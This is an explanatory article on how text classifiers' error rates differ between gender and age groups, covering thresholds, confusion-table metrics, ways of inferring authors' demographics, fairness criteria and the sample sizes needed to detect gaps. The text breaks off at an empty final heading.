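# How the error rates of text classifiers differ by gender and age, and why

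## Text classifiers, their two kinds of error, and the groups compared

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories. A spam filter, for example, labels each email "spam" or "not spam". Other classifiers sort film reviews into positive and negative, look for hateful comments or signs of depression in online posts, or estimate whether a machine wrote an essay. All of them make mistakes, and their error rates may differ between groups of people. A classifier may miss sadness more often when a man expresses it, or flag more harmless comments by older people than by younger ones. Measuring such a difference requires deciding what counts as a mistake and which people to compare.

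### From word lists to prompted language models

The simplest text classifiers search a text for words from a list of positive and negative words. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, describes a list with 6,885 entries, including "admirable" and "dazzling" as positive words and "awful" and "foul" as negative ones. VADER, which uses a word list made for social media, combines the words it finds into a single score between −1 and 1. Anyone can read the list to see why a classifier gave a particular result. But the classifier needs extra rules to handle negation, because otherwise it counts "I didn't like this film" as praise.

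In supervised learning, people label a set of texts by hand, and the program works out which features go with which label. Jurafsky and Martin demonstrate this with naive Bayes, one of the oldest methods, on five tiny film reviews, three negative and two positive. "Predictable" and "no" occur only in the negative reviews, and "fun" only in a positive one. To classify the new review "predictable with no fun", the program takes each category's share of the training reviews and multiplies it by a figure for how frequent each known word is in that category. The product for the negative category is nearly twice as large, so the program labels the review negative. It learned to associate "predictable" with negative reviews from the training texts, and it would have learned an accidental association just as readily.

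Many newer trained classifiers start from a language model such as BERT or RoBERTa, a network that has learned the patterns of a language from large amounts of unlabelled text. The developer then trains the model further on labelled examples of one task, which is called fine-tuning.

Prompting requires few or no labelled examples. The user instructs a large language model to answer, say, "negative", "neutral" or "positive", and uses the reply as the label. Prompting is called "zero-shot" when the instruction contains no examples and "few-shot" when it contains a handful. It takes no programming skill, which *Navigating the Risks of Using Large Language Models for Text Annotation* (2025) gives as one reason it has spread among social scientists.

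Prompted language models are convenient, but they are often still less accurate than fine-tuned models. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, tested 19 language models on 18 classification tasks without giving them examples. A fine-tuned RoBERTa model from 2023 outscored the best of them on 9 of the 17 tasks where the two could be compared. It scored 71.6 out of 100 against 61.9 in recognising emotions, and 62.5 against 59.7 in sorting implicit hate speech. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) reports the same pattern for a political science task, where small fine-tuned models beat language models 100 to 6,000 times their size. Word lists, fine-tuned models and prompted models therefore all remain in use, and a gap between groups measured in one of them may not appear in another.

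### How a score becomes a yes or no

Many classifiers first compute a score, then use it to assign a category. The threshold is the score above which the classifier gives a positive answer. "Positive" means only that the classifier reports the property it tests for, even if that property is unpleasant.

Perspective API, for example, scores comments for toxicity, roughly rudeness that is likely to drive people out of a discussion. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered it for free since 2017 and is closing it at the end of 2026. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. The service only returns a score between 0 and 1, and whoever runs the website decides what score is too high. The default limit in Talk, a commenting system, is 0.8, according to the Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* page. If a comment exceeds the limit, Talk warns the commenter and offers a chance to rewrite it.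 If the new version still exceeds it, Talk withholds the comment and passes it to a moderator.

The same page explains 0.8 as "80%" and refers to a toxic probability, which is a doubtful reading. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, point out that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection in which half the comments were toxic. Hardly any real comment section has that proportion, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that eight in ten comments with that score are toxic. They also surveyed 241 papers that use or study the service, and they criticise researchers for setting thresholds study by study, often without reporting them.

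Raising a threshold makes the classifier flag fewer texts, so it wrongly flags fewer harmless comments but misses more hateful ones. Lowering it does the reverse. Only a classifier whose scores perfectly separated hateful from harmless comments would avoid this trade-off. A tool with three categories needs two thresholds. With VADER, for example, researchers commonly count a score of 0.05 or more as positive, −0.05 or less as negative, and anything in between as neutral.

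With prompted models, the threshold is mostly hidden because the model replies with a word. Ibrahim and Zaki tested 19 services and found that none returned usable probabilities, so they had to ask each model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. "Decision models", first sold in September 2026, return a probability for every category, so users can set a threshold directly. These probabilities also need checking, because when Jev, the first commercial decision model, classified empathy in peer-support conversations, it gave 78% of the items a confidence of at least 0.9 and was right on only 38% of those.

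### Four rates from one table

Suppose a classifier looks for hateful comments on a news site. It processes 1,000 comments by younger people and 1,000 by older people, and 200 in each group really are hateful. The figures are invented.

| | Younger authors | Older authors |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful and flagged (true positives) | 120 | 180 |
| Hateful but not flagged (false negatives) | 80 | 20 |
| Harmless but flagged (false positives) | 20 | 80 |
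| Harmless and not flagged (true negatives) | 780 | 720 |

Everything else follows from these eight numbers.

- **Accuracy** is the share of all answers that are correct: (120 + 780) / 1,000 = 90% for younger authors and (180 + 720) / 1,000 = 90% for older ones.
- The **false negative rate** is the share of texts with the property that the classifier misses: 80 / 200 = 40% for younger authors, 20 / 200 = 10% for older ones. Many studies report its complement, known as sensitivity, recall or the true positive rate, which here is 60% and 90%.
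- The **false positive rate** is the share of texts without the property that the classifier says have it: 20 / 800 = 2.5% and 80 / 800 = 10%.
- **Precision** is the share of positive answers that are correct: 120 / 140 = 86% and 180 / 260 = 69%.

Someone who saw only the accuracy would conclude that the classifier works equally well for both groups. In fact it misses hateful comments by younger people four times as often, and it flags harmless comments by older people four times as often. An error gap is the difference between two groups in one stated error rate, so this classifier has two: 30 percentage points in the false negative rate, higher for younger authors, and 7.5 points in the false positive rate, higher for older authors. (Definitions of fairness differ over which rates ought to match, and small samples can produce gaps by chance.)

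Accuracy is misleading even within one group when the property is rare. Jurafsky and Martin imagine a pie company searching a million tweets for the 100 that mention its pies. A program that labels every tweet "not about pie" is right 99.99% of the time but finds none of the 100.

The false positive rate is also easy to confuse with the share of flags that are wrong. For the older authors in the table, the classifier flags 10% of harmless comments, yet 31% of the comments it flags are harmless. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) gives a real example from a test on machine-generated text. Among texts about gay people, Perspective flagged 87 correctly and 508 wrongly, many of the latter apparently because they contained the word "gay". Its precision on these texts was therefore about 15%. Calculating the false positive rate would also require the number of harmless texts that Perspective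 did not flag.

### Prevalence and the reference label

The example set prevalence, the share of a group's texts that truly have the property sought, at 20% for both age groups. In real collections, prevalence varies considerably. *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias* (Huang, Xing and colleagues, 2020) combines tweets in five languages that earlier researchers had labelled for hate speech. The hateful share ranged from 8.9% in Polish to 39.7% in Spanish. This gap is weak evidence about Poles and Spaniards, since the Polish tweets centre on a few dozen popular accounts. Such differences matter when interpreting results, because precision changes with prevalence even when both error rates stay the same.

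To count a classifier's errors, someone has to supply the correct answer for every text. This answer is called the reference label (many papers say "gold label"), and it may come from the text's author, an annotator who reads the text afterwards, a questionnaire, or a record such as a diagnosis.

These sources can disagree. In a dataset called enISEAR, people described an event in which they had felt a particular emotion. The dataset's makers removed the emotion word, and five annotators per text tried to pick the right emotion from a list of seven. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the annotators chose a different emotion from the writer's about a quarter of the time. A classifier that agreed with the annotators on those texts would be wrong by the writers' labels. If annotators misread one gender more than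 the other, the choice of labels alone could create or remove a gender gap in error rates.

### Who wrote the text and who it is about

"The classifier is less accurate for women" can mean that it is less accurate on text written by women or on text about women. In *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020) distinguished the gender of the person speaking, the person spoken to and the person spoken about, and argued that each affects the wording differently. For error gaps, the useful distinction is between author groups, defined by the gender or age of the person who wrote the text, and described groups, defined by the gender or age of the person the text is about, such as a patient or the target of an insult.

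Smirnov and colleagues compared groups of authors using 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a platform where people share how they feel, tag each post with a mood and can state their gender. Word lists, fine-tuned models and prompted models all misclassified the sentiment of men's posts more often than that of women's. None of the preregistered comparisons showed a significantly higher error for women.

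*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) compares groups that the texts describe. Wang and Song filled each of 421 sentence templates, 325 of them hateful, with the names of seven groups, so only the name varied. Two of the four prompted models they tested missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about the other six groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points, even though both models had an overall balanced accuracy (the average of the share of hateful texts and the share of harmless texts classified correctly) above 95%.

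So men fare worse on TalkLife and women fare worse in the templates. These results are compatible because they concern different tasks, and a hateful sentence about women may have an author of any gender, so neither result predicts the other.

The literature nonetheless tends not to separate errors that depend on who is described from errors that depend on who is writing. Jurafsky and Martin warn that toxicity classifiers can silence people, and group false alarms on sentences that mention women with false alarms on texts written in African American English. Smirnov and colleagues support the idea that algorithms often do worse on women's data by citing work on automatic captions, face images and machine translation, none of which tests how well a program classifies what women write. Huang and colleagues observed that earlier fairness tests of text classifiers mostly relied on Wikipedia comments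 or artificial sentences, with no information about real authors. A classifier could pass those tests and still make more errors on women's posts than on men's.

### Who bears the errors

In comment moderation, a false positive affects the author, whose harmless post is held back or removed. A false negative affects the people the post attacks and anyone else who reads it.

When a study compares groups described in the texts, the person harmed by an error may not belong to the group named in the result. Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024) found in *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* that hate speech detectors assign higher scores merely because a text mentions certain identities, and that they often confuse hatefulness with negative emotion. A man who angrily objects to an insult against women could therefore have his post removed. Researchers would count this as a false positive for texts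 about women, although the removed post was a man's defence of them.

In screening for depression, unlike in most uses, a false negative is usually worse than a false positive, because nobody offers the depressed person help. Smirnov and colleagues raise this concern about men, whose distress the classifiers miss more often than women's. A false positive may lead to an unwanted approach or a mistaken note in a file, which is harmful but usually less so. For detectors of machine-written text, the false positive is again the worse error, since a student who wrote every word can be accused of cheating.

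The invented table can describe either situation. If the classifier moderates comments, older people lose 80 harmless comments and younger people lose 20. If it instead detects depression, and each text comes from a different person, 80 younger people and 20 older people would go without help.

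## Establishing the gender and age behind a text

In the invented table, each commenter's age group was known, but most collections of text carry no such information. Researchers can ask the authors, consult a record, or guess from a photograph, a name or the writing itself. They can also write their own sentences, in which one word indicates whether the person described is a man or a woman. Methods that sort real people put some of them in the wrong group or leave some out, which can make a gap in error rates look smaller or larger than it is, or make one appear where none exists.

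### Self-report and records

For gender identity, a person's own answer is the best reference. *Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities* rates self-identification as more valid than records or name-based guesses, but rules it out as unworkable for a dataset as large as its own. Platforms such as TalkLife avoid this problem by letting users state their gender, but those who do may write differently from those who leave the field blank.

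Some people also give a false gender or age. PAN13, a widely used collection of online conversations, includes posts by people who pretend to be minors. Chen, Roth and Falenska (2024), in *What Can Go Wrong in Authorship Profiling*, excluded these posts, but could do so only because the file names marked them.

Administrative records cover people who would never answer a survey, but they rarely come attached to the texts a researcher wants to study. Medical notes are an exception, though the record gives the gender and age of the patient, not of the doctor or nurse who wrote the note. The recorded gender can also be wrong. Xue, Chayko and Singh (2026), in *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records*, did not use the gender field in a Boston hospital's records because such fields often reflect the sex assigned at birth for transgender and non-binary patients.

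### Photographs and names

Huang and colleagues had only public Twitter profiles, so they ran the profile pictures through Face++, a commercial service that estimates gender, age and race from a face. To check its estimates, they drew 50 profiles in each language, had three crowdworkers judge every photo, and took the majority vote as the correct answer. For age, the choice was only between the younger and the older half of the users.

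| Language | Gender accuracy | Age accuracy | Median age, used as the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 94% | 86% | 29 |
| Italian | 98% | 82% | 43 |
| Polish | 98% | 88% | 38 |
| Portuguese | 92% | 82% | 26 |
| Spanish | 90% | 76% | 27 |
| Overall | 94.4% | 82.8% | |

These figures are rough. With 50 profiles, a measured accuracy of 86% could reflect a true accuracy of anywhere from about 74% to 93%. The crowdworkers agreed on 98% of the gender judgements but only 80% of the age judgements, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the votes are not ground truth. If a user's profile picture shows her daughter, the software and the crowdworkers will make the same mistake, and their agreement will be counted as a success.

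Tools that guess gender from names look up how often a name belongs to a woman in some reference population. If 77% of the people called Leslie there are women, the tool labels every Leslie a woman and is wrong about the other 23%. *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* (Lockhart, King and Munsch, 2023) compared such guesses with the answers of 19,924 social science authors. The most popular tool, genderize.io, was wrong for only 4.6% of them, but it was wrong 3.5 times as often for women as for men. The error rate was 43% for Chinese women and 13% for Chinese men. *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026) reports that another tool, genderComputer, matched human judgements of names 84% of the time but identified only 59% of the women before an adjustment.

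*Performance of name-to-gender inference* reports that discarding guesses below a confidence threshold reduces mistakes among the remaining names, but removes a disproportionate number of people from Asian countries. Language models behave as if they applied such a threshold. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, gave 10,000 Chinese names in Latin spelling to several tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 left 92% of them unlabelled. Its labels matched the name's majority gender for 85% of the rest, against 70% for genderize.io on the much larger share that it labelled. On the 735 names that both tools labelled, they were equally accurate.

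### How wrong labels shrink a gap

Suppose a classifier misses 30% of men's sad posts and 20% of women's, a true gap of 10 points, and that men and women wrote equal numbers of these posts. Let *a* be the accuracy of the gender label. Assume that the label is wrong equally often for both genders, and that its mistakes have nothing to do with whether the classifier errs. Of the posts labelled as men's, a share *a* really are men's and the remaining 1 − *a* are women's. Writing *m* and *w* for the true error rates of men and women:

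- observed rate for "men" = *a* × *m* + (1 − *a*) × *w*
- observed rate for "women" = *a* × *w* + (1 − *a*) × *m*
- observed gap = (2*a* − 1) × (*m* − *w*)

With *a* = 0.94, the figure for Face++ and gender in English, the classifier appears to miss 29.4% of men's sad posts and 20.6% of women's, so the 10-point gap appears as 8.8 points. With *a* = 0.86, the figure for age, a 10-point gap between age groups appears as 7.2 points. With *a* = 0.5, the labels are random and the gap disappears.

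*Noise-tolerant fair classification* (Lamy, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) proves a more general version, in which the observed gap is (1 − α − β) times the true one, where α and β are the shares of each labelled group that really belong to the other group. The general formula matters when the groups differ in size. If women wrote only a fifth of the posts, a label that is right for 94% of each gender would shrink a true gap of 10 points to 7.8, compared with 8.8 for groups of equal size, because the 6% of men's posts that are mislabelled would make up a fifth of the posts labelled as women's.

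Chance aside, errors of this kind cannot create a gap or reverse its direction, so a gap measured with such labels is, if anything, too small. A researcher who knows the labels' accuracy, *a*, can correct for this by dividing the gap by 2*a* − 1, but an inaccurate estimate of *a* will make the corrected gap inaccurate too. If the true accuracy for age in English is between 74% and 93%, an observed gap of 7.2 points could mean a true gap of anywhere from about 8 to 15 points.

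### Errors that are not random

The formula fails when the label's mistakes and the classifier's mistakes have a common cause. The best-known analysis comes from American lending. Credit card and car loan companies have to show that they do not discriminate by race, but they are not allowed to require applicants to state it, so regulators have guessed it from surnames and addresses. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives an invented example with two neighbourhoods. In the rich one live 70 people of race A and 30 of race B, and the lender approves everyone. In the poor one the numbers are reversed, and the lender rejects everyone. The true approval rates are 70% for race A and 30% for race B, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who assigns race by neighbourhood labels 70% of the people correctly and, by the formula, should see a gap of 16 points, but instead sees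 approval rates of 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points.

Something similar could happen with profile pictures. If older people who choose a youthful photo also write in a youthful way, the software will put older people whose texts resemble younger people's in the "younger" group. The writing of the two labelled groups will then differ more than that of the real age groups.

Pipal and colleagues measured both kinds of distortion on 19,998 North Carolina voters who had stated their race. When each voter was assigned a single guessed race, the difference between white and Black voters in Democratic registration came out 36% to 65% too small with every tool. Haiku gave no usable label for about half of the voters, and those without labels were disproportionately older Black people. Partly for this reason, the age difference between white and Black voters was 10.3 years using Haiku's labels, compared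 with a true difference of 4.3. A researcher computes a gap in a classifier's error rates in the same way as these gaps in party and age, as a difference between the averages of two labelled groups.

One remedy is to keep the probabilities and count each Leslie as 77% woman and 23% man. Chen, Kallus and colleagues found that this tends to understate gaps. It understated the registration gap by 58% to 81%, more than single guesses did. BIRDiE, a method that models race and the outcome together, came within about one percentage point of the true 53-point gap. Pipal and colleagues know of no equally well-tested method for gender.

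Repairing an unfair classifier without complete demographic labels seems to be easier than measuring its error gaps without them. *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* (2025) reports that repairs using reasonably accurate guesses at the labels left classifiers fairer than no repair. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) hid some or all of the labels from the repair methods. This changed the recommended repair in 37% of comparisons, but rerunning the audit with a different random seed changed it in 54%. Tomar still used the true labels to measure the gaps, so the result does not show that the gaps can be measured without them.

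### Guessing from the text itself

Programs can also predict gender and age from the writing, though not well. The best model that Chen, Roth and Falenska tested identified gender correctly for 64% of authors in PAN13 and 79% in a collection of blogs, where random guessing would get 50%. When they trained it on one collection and tested it on the other, the figures fell to 55% and 69%. Most models tested across collections in this way predicted age no better than always naming the most common age band would. The gender model tended to make stereotyped mistakes, classifying men who wrote about shoes and handbags as women and women who wrote about games as men.

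Newer models can make the same kind of mistake. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six language models to match three exam answers to their authors, aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer. DeepSeek V4 attributed it to an adult in 38 of 42 trials, while Claude Fable 5 did so in only 3 of 36. With only three texts, the test illustrates the mistake but can't establish an error rate. Editing by language models is a further problem. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that it makes classifiers guess "male" more often.

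The main objection to guessing gender from text is that the guess and the classifier under test respond to the same words. This is a bigger problem than low accuracy, because random errors would only shrink the gap between genders. Imagine 100 harmless posts by men and 100 by women, with swearing in 20 of each. A hate speech classifier wrongly flags every post with swearing, so its false positive rate is 20% for both genders. A program then guesses each writer's gender. It labels everyone who swears a man and splits the other 160 posts evenly, so its labels are right half the time. It assigns 120 posts to men, of which 40 are flagged, and 80 to women, of which none are flagged. The researcher therefore reports false positive rates of 33% for men and 0% for women, although the true rates are equal.

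For this reason, Huang and colleagues did not use the tweets to assign authors to groups. In their English data, two offensive words that an earlier study had associated with Black authors were more typical of white authors. The earlier study had inferred race from the text. The two studies also used different tweets, so the method of grouping may not fully explain the difference.

### Template sentences

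Researchers can fill a template such as "My ___ was furious about the delay" with words that differ only in gender ("grandfather" and "grandmother") or only in age ("grandfather" and "grandson"). The correct answer is the same for both sentences in a pair, so if a classifier treats them differently, the changed word is the cause. Researchers can produce thousands of such pairs without mislabelling anyone or using private data. The Equity Evaluation Corpus, built in 2018 to test sentiment analysis, combines templates with names and gendered words in this way.

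However, templates test only groups described in the text, and their sentences tend to be short and artificial. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, made their templates more natural by starting from real tweets. They took 109 tweets in which non-binary users had used a slur without apparent hostility, and replaced the slur with each of eight others in turn. They picked tweets that an existing classifier had scored as highly toxic, so the set shows how classifiers fail on difficult posts but not how often they fail in ordinary use.

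Whether a sentence with a slur is harmful can depend on who wrote it, so the annotators in this work judged each sentence twice, once assuming that the writer belonged to the group the slur targets and once assuming that the writer did not. The method is limited because a difference in the classifier's output does not prove an error when the right answer changes with the writer or the inserted word.

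### Where to divide the ages

Studies of gender mostly use the same two categories, but each study of age groups people differently. Huang and colleagues split the data for each language at its median age, so a 35-year-old counts as older in the English data and younger in the Italian. Chen, Roth and Falenska used the bands 13–17, 23–27 and 33–47, which leave out everyone from 18 to 22, from 28 to 32 and over 47. In their hospital study, Xue and colleagues divided patients into four groups, the oldest aged 63 to 91. A finding about "older" people in one of these studies may therefore not apply to the "older" people in another.

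Wide age groups can also hide a high error rate among a small part of the group. Suppose a classifier errs on 10% of texts by people aged 65 or under and on 30% of texts by people over 65, who make up 5% of the older half. The error rate is then 11% for the older half and 10% for the younger half, a gap of only one percentage point.

An author's age also indicates their generation. The blog collection dates from 2004, and its teenage authors are now in their late thirties. An error gap for teenagers in this collection may therefore reflect how people born around 1990 wrote rather than how teenagers write today.

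### People outside the two categories

Nearly all of this research sorts people into men and women. Dorn and colleagues cite a review of about 200 papers on gender bias in language technology, almost all of which treated gender as binary. Researchers often blame the available datasets for this, and *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025) quotes examples from their papers.

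Such data still include non-binary people, but the tools count them as men or women. Lockhart and colleagues had 139 non-binary respondents, and every name tool misgendered all of them. They were 0.7% of the sample, so this hardly affected overall accuracy. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025) describes a procedure that combined names with human judgements of perceived gender. It was right for 98% of 811 academics but wrong for all 15 who were non-binary. The human judges had recognised three of them, but the procedure applied the names first and never used those judgements.

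Studies that do include non-binary people have to find them by other means. Dorn and colleagues based their templates on tweets from a collection of 3 million by about 3,000 users who state non-binary pronouns in their profiles. Xue and colleagues searched 331,794 hospital notes for terms such as "transgender" and "nonbinary", then read the candidates to check that the term referred to the patient, which left 366 notes. Both methods find people whose gender identity is visible in writing, so error rates for them may not hold for people who keep it private.

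### The privacy cost

Better labels require more personal data, and a list that links people's posts to their gender and age can be misused. Researchers who infer these traits instead of asking give people no chance to refuse. Lockhart and colleagues advise researchers not to infer gender unless they can justify it. Huang and colleagues published their inferred labels with scrambled user and tweet identifiers, and withheld the photos and profiles.

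A dataset's owner can also add errors deliberately, flipping each person's recorded gender with a known probability before release so that no single entry proves that person's gender. Lamy and colleagues show that this meets a formal standard called differential privacy. If the owner flips a quarter of the labels, *a* is 0.75 and the observed gap is half the true one, so an analyst can double it to estimate the true gap. Because the owner flips the labels at random, the formula's central assumption holds by design. But doubling the gap also doubles its random error, so the analyst needs roughly four times as many texts for the same precision.

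## Calculating an error gap and testing whether it is real

Once every text has a group and a reference label, researchers can calculate an error gap by subtracting one group's error rate from another's. The same errors can produce a large gap or almost none, depending on the measure, and every measure leaves something out. A gap may also be no larger than chance would produce.

### Differences, ratios and the 80% rule

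The invented classifier described earlier misses 30% of men's sad posts and 20% of women's, an absolute difference of 10 percentage points. In relative terms, it misses men's sad posts 50% more often. It finds 70% of men's sad posts and 80% of women's, so men's success rate is 0.875 times women's. All three figures are correct, but relative figures exaggerate a gap when errors are rare. A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% doubles the error rate but affects only one more text in a thousand. Absolute differences can understate a gap, because one percentage point matters little between 40% and 41% but means twice as many false accusations between 1% and 2%. Reporting both groups' rates avoids these problems.

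Under the 80% rule, a difference is acceptable if the worse-off group's rate is at least 80% of the better-off group's. The rule comes from US hiring guidelines, which compare the shares of applicants who get the job. For classifiers, the result depends on whether the researcher compares successes or errors. Goodman-Meza, Martinello and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Accurately Identify People Who Inject Drugs*, ran a prompted model, Llama 3.3, on the discharge summaries of 859 patients at a Sydney hospital. The model identified 85.4% of the women who injected drugs and 80.2% of the men, a ratio of 0.94, which passes the rule. But it missed 14.6% of the women and 19.8% of the men, so it missed men 36% more often.

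The invented comment table has the same problem. The classifier correctly leaves 97.5% of younger people's harmless comments and 90% of older people's unflagged, a ratio of 0.92, although it wrongly flags older people's four times as often. If one group's success rate is 100%, the rule allows an error rate of up to 20% in the other.

### Which rates have to match

Three fairness criteria recur in this literature, and Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, sets out all of them:

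- **Equal opportunity** requires the same false negative rate in both groups, or equivalently the same true positive rate.
- **Equalised odds** requires the same false negative rate and the same false positive rate.
- **Demographic parity** requires the same share of positive answers, whether or not those answers are right.

The classifier in the invented table violates all three. Its two error rates differ by age, and it flags 14% of younger people's comments compared with 26% of older people's.

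Demographic parity does not measure errors. In the Sydney hospital, 27% of the patients under 52 injected drugs, compared with 7% of the older ones, so a model that made no mistakes would violate demographic parity. One advantage is that it needs no reference labels. In *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, Kher, Do and colleagues (2026) choose between classifiers while cases are still arriving. They can update the demographic parity gap immediately, but have to wait for the true outcome to update the gaps for the other two criteria.

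Demographic parity is also easy to misread. Goodman-Meza and colleagues list it as 0.756 for younger patients and 0.964 for older ones, but these figures match the shares of patients the model classified as negative. It classified 24% of the younger patients and 4% of the older ones as positive. They therefore report that the model classified Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander patients as positive less often than other patients, when it did so more often (42% against 12%).

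Many other measures have different names but similar definitions. *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* (Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah, 2021) groups a broad range of them under three general formulas. The criteria can conflict when prevalence differs between groups.

### The equality difference

Researchers studying hate speech often report the equality difference, which is the sum of the absolute differences between each group's error rate and the overall error rate. Huang and colleagues used it for their tweets, with two groups for each attribute.

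With two groups, the equality difference is simply the ordinary gap. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the groups' false positive rates and *p* the first group's share of the harmless texts:

- overall rate = *p* × *r*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *r*₂
- distance of the first group from it = (1 − *p*) × |*r*₁ − *r*₂|
- distance of the second group from it = *p* × |*r*₁ − *r*₂|
- sum of the two distances = |*r*₁ − *r*₂|

The share *p* cancels out, so this holds however unequal the groups are in size. In the invented table, the overall false positive rate is 6.25% and each age group is 3.75 points away from it, which adds up to the same 7.5 points as before.

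A reader can therefore convert such results directly into percentage points. For one neural network on the English tweets, Huang and colleagues report an equality difference of 0.118 by age, which is a gap of 11.8 points in the false positive rate. Readers can't tell from this figure whether younger or older people had the higher rate, because taking absolute values removes the direction of the gap.

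The sum also grows with the number of groups. Four groups of equal size with error rates of 0%, 0%, 10% and 10% have an equality difference of 20 points, even though no two groups differ by more than 10. An equality difference for two genders is therefore not comparable with one for six age bands.

### Measures that need no threshold

All the measures so far depend on the threshold, so changing it can change the gap. The area under the curve (AUC) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the property scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it. An AUC of 1.0 means every text with the property scores higher than every text without it, and random scores would give 0.5.

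Comparing the AUC within each group can miss a gap in error rates, as Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) show in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. Suppose harmless comments score between 0 and 0.2 and hateful ones between 0.5 and 0.6, but any comment that mentions gay people scores 0.4 higher. Within each group, every hateful comment scores higher than every harmless one, so the AUC is 1.0. Yet a threshold of 0.5, which catches every hateful comment, also flags many harmless comments that mention gay people and no other harmless comments.

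Borkan and colleagues therefore added two comparisons across groups. The first measures how often harmless texts about the group score lower than toxic texts from the rest of the data, and a low value suggests false positives for the group. The second measures how often toxic texts about the group score higher than harmless texts from the rest, and a low value suggests false negatives. They tested both on an early version of Perspective, using template sentences. For sentences containing "homosexual", the AUC within the group was 0.98, but the first comparison gave 0.43, which means that harmless sentences with that word scored higher than toxic sentences about other groups more often than not.

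Another measure, the average equality gap, compares the scores of texts with the same label, such as harmless texts about the group and other harmless texts. It runs from −0.5 to 0.5, with 0 as the ideal, and its sign shows whether the group's scores are higher or lower. It detects smaller shifts than the AUCs do. In one simulated case it was 0.42 while all three AUCs were at least 0.99. Such a shift may do no harm if the threshold is well above both sets of harmless scores. However, an average equality gap of 0 guarantees equal rates at only one threshold, which may not be the one in use. None of these measures changes when a group's scores are only more spread out around the same average, as long as the scores of harmful and harmless texts don't overlap.

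The AUC measures suit a developer who does not know which threshold customers will choose, but they do not apply to prompted models that return no score. For a system already in operation, the error rates at its actual threshold are more informative.

### Equal errors from a classifier that barely works

A program that never flags anything has a false negative rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0% in every group, so it satisfies equalised odds. A program that decides what to flag by flipping a coin also satisfies it.

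In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, a BERT classifier had an AUC of only 0.58 on the English tweets, against 0.94 for the best network. BERT's gaps by age were 0.4 points in the false negative rate and 1.2 in the false positive rate, while the best network's were 4.1 and 11.8. On the Polish tweets BERT's AUC was 0.47, slightly worse than chance, and its gaps were again far smaller than the other classifiers'. Huang and colleagues describe BERT as less accurate but also less biased on most of the datasets. Its failure to distinguish hateful from harmless tweets in any group better explains the small gaps. Because this kind of failure makes gaps smaller than a useful classifier's would be, comparing fairness makes sense only between classifiers that do the task reasonably well.

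### How large a gap chance can produce

A researcher measures a classifier's error gap on one sample of texts, and another sample would have given a somewhat different gap. Kher and colleagues note that researchers have given less attention to this uncertainty than to methods for training fairer models.

Return to the classifier that misses 30% of men's sad posts and 20% of women's, and suppose that the sample contained 100 sad posts by each. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary from sample to sample, follows from the two rates:

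- standard error = √(0.30 × 0.70 / 100 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 100) = 0.061
- 95% confidence interval = 0.10 ± 1.96 × 0.061, or about −2 to 22 points

The data are compatible with no gap and with one of 20 points. If the true gap is 10 points, a study of this size has only a 38% chance of finding it statistically significant, meaning that the interval excludes zero. To raise that chance, called the study's power, to the customary 80%, the researcher needs about 290 sad posts per group:

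- number per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.80) / 0.10² ≈ 290

Finding 290 sad posts in each group takes 1,450 posts per group if 20% are sad, or over 3,200 if 9% are. Detecting a smaller gap takes far more sad posts, about 1,090 per group to distinguish an error rate of 25% from one of 20%.

Ethayarajh calculates that establishing a five-point gap in accuracy takes far more examples, 11,903 in total, because the method used is cautious. It holds for samples of any size and assumes the largest possible variance. With error rates near 50%, the ordinary calculation requires about 1,540 examples for the same gap. Ethayarajh concludes that existing test sets can establish only egregious gaps, and gives the example of WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences for testing whether programs rely on gender stereotypes when they work out whom a pronoun refers to. WinoBias can establish gaps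 of 9.75 points or more by the cautious method, but gaps of about 3.5 points by the ordinary one. The conclusion is therefore too pessimistic for sets of that size, though not for a sample with 100 positives per group.

An interval that includes zero does not show that the groups are equal. In the Sydney study, the share missed was 5 points higher for men than for women, with an interval from −7 to 18, so the model could be missing men far more often than women or somewhat less often. The model also missed 14 of 121 younger people who injected drugs and 13 of 28 older ones, a gap of 35 points with an interval from about 16 to 54. This is reasonably strong evidence that the model misses older people in this group more often, even though there were only 28 of them, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

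Template sentences need a different calculation because each sentence appears in two versions. Suppose a classifier misses 30 of 100 hateful sentences when they mention women and 20 when they mention men, and all 20 are among the 30. The results then differ for ten sentences, and in each of these the classifier misses only the version that mentions women. If gender made no difference, all ten would go in the same direction about once in 500 tries. The gap is therefore well established, even though the error rates are the same as for the sad posts.

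### Counting the same evidence more than once

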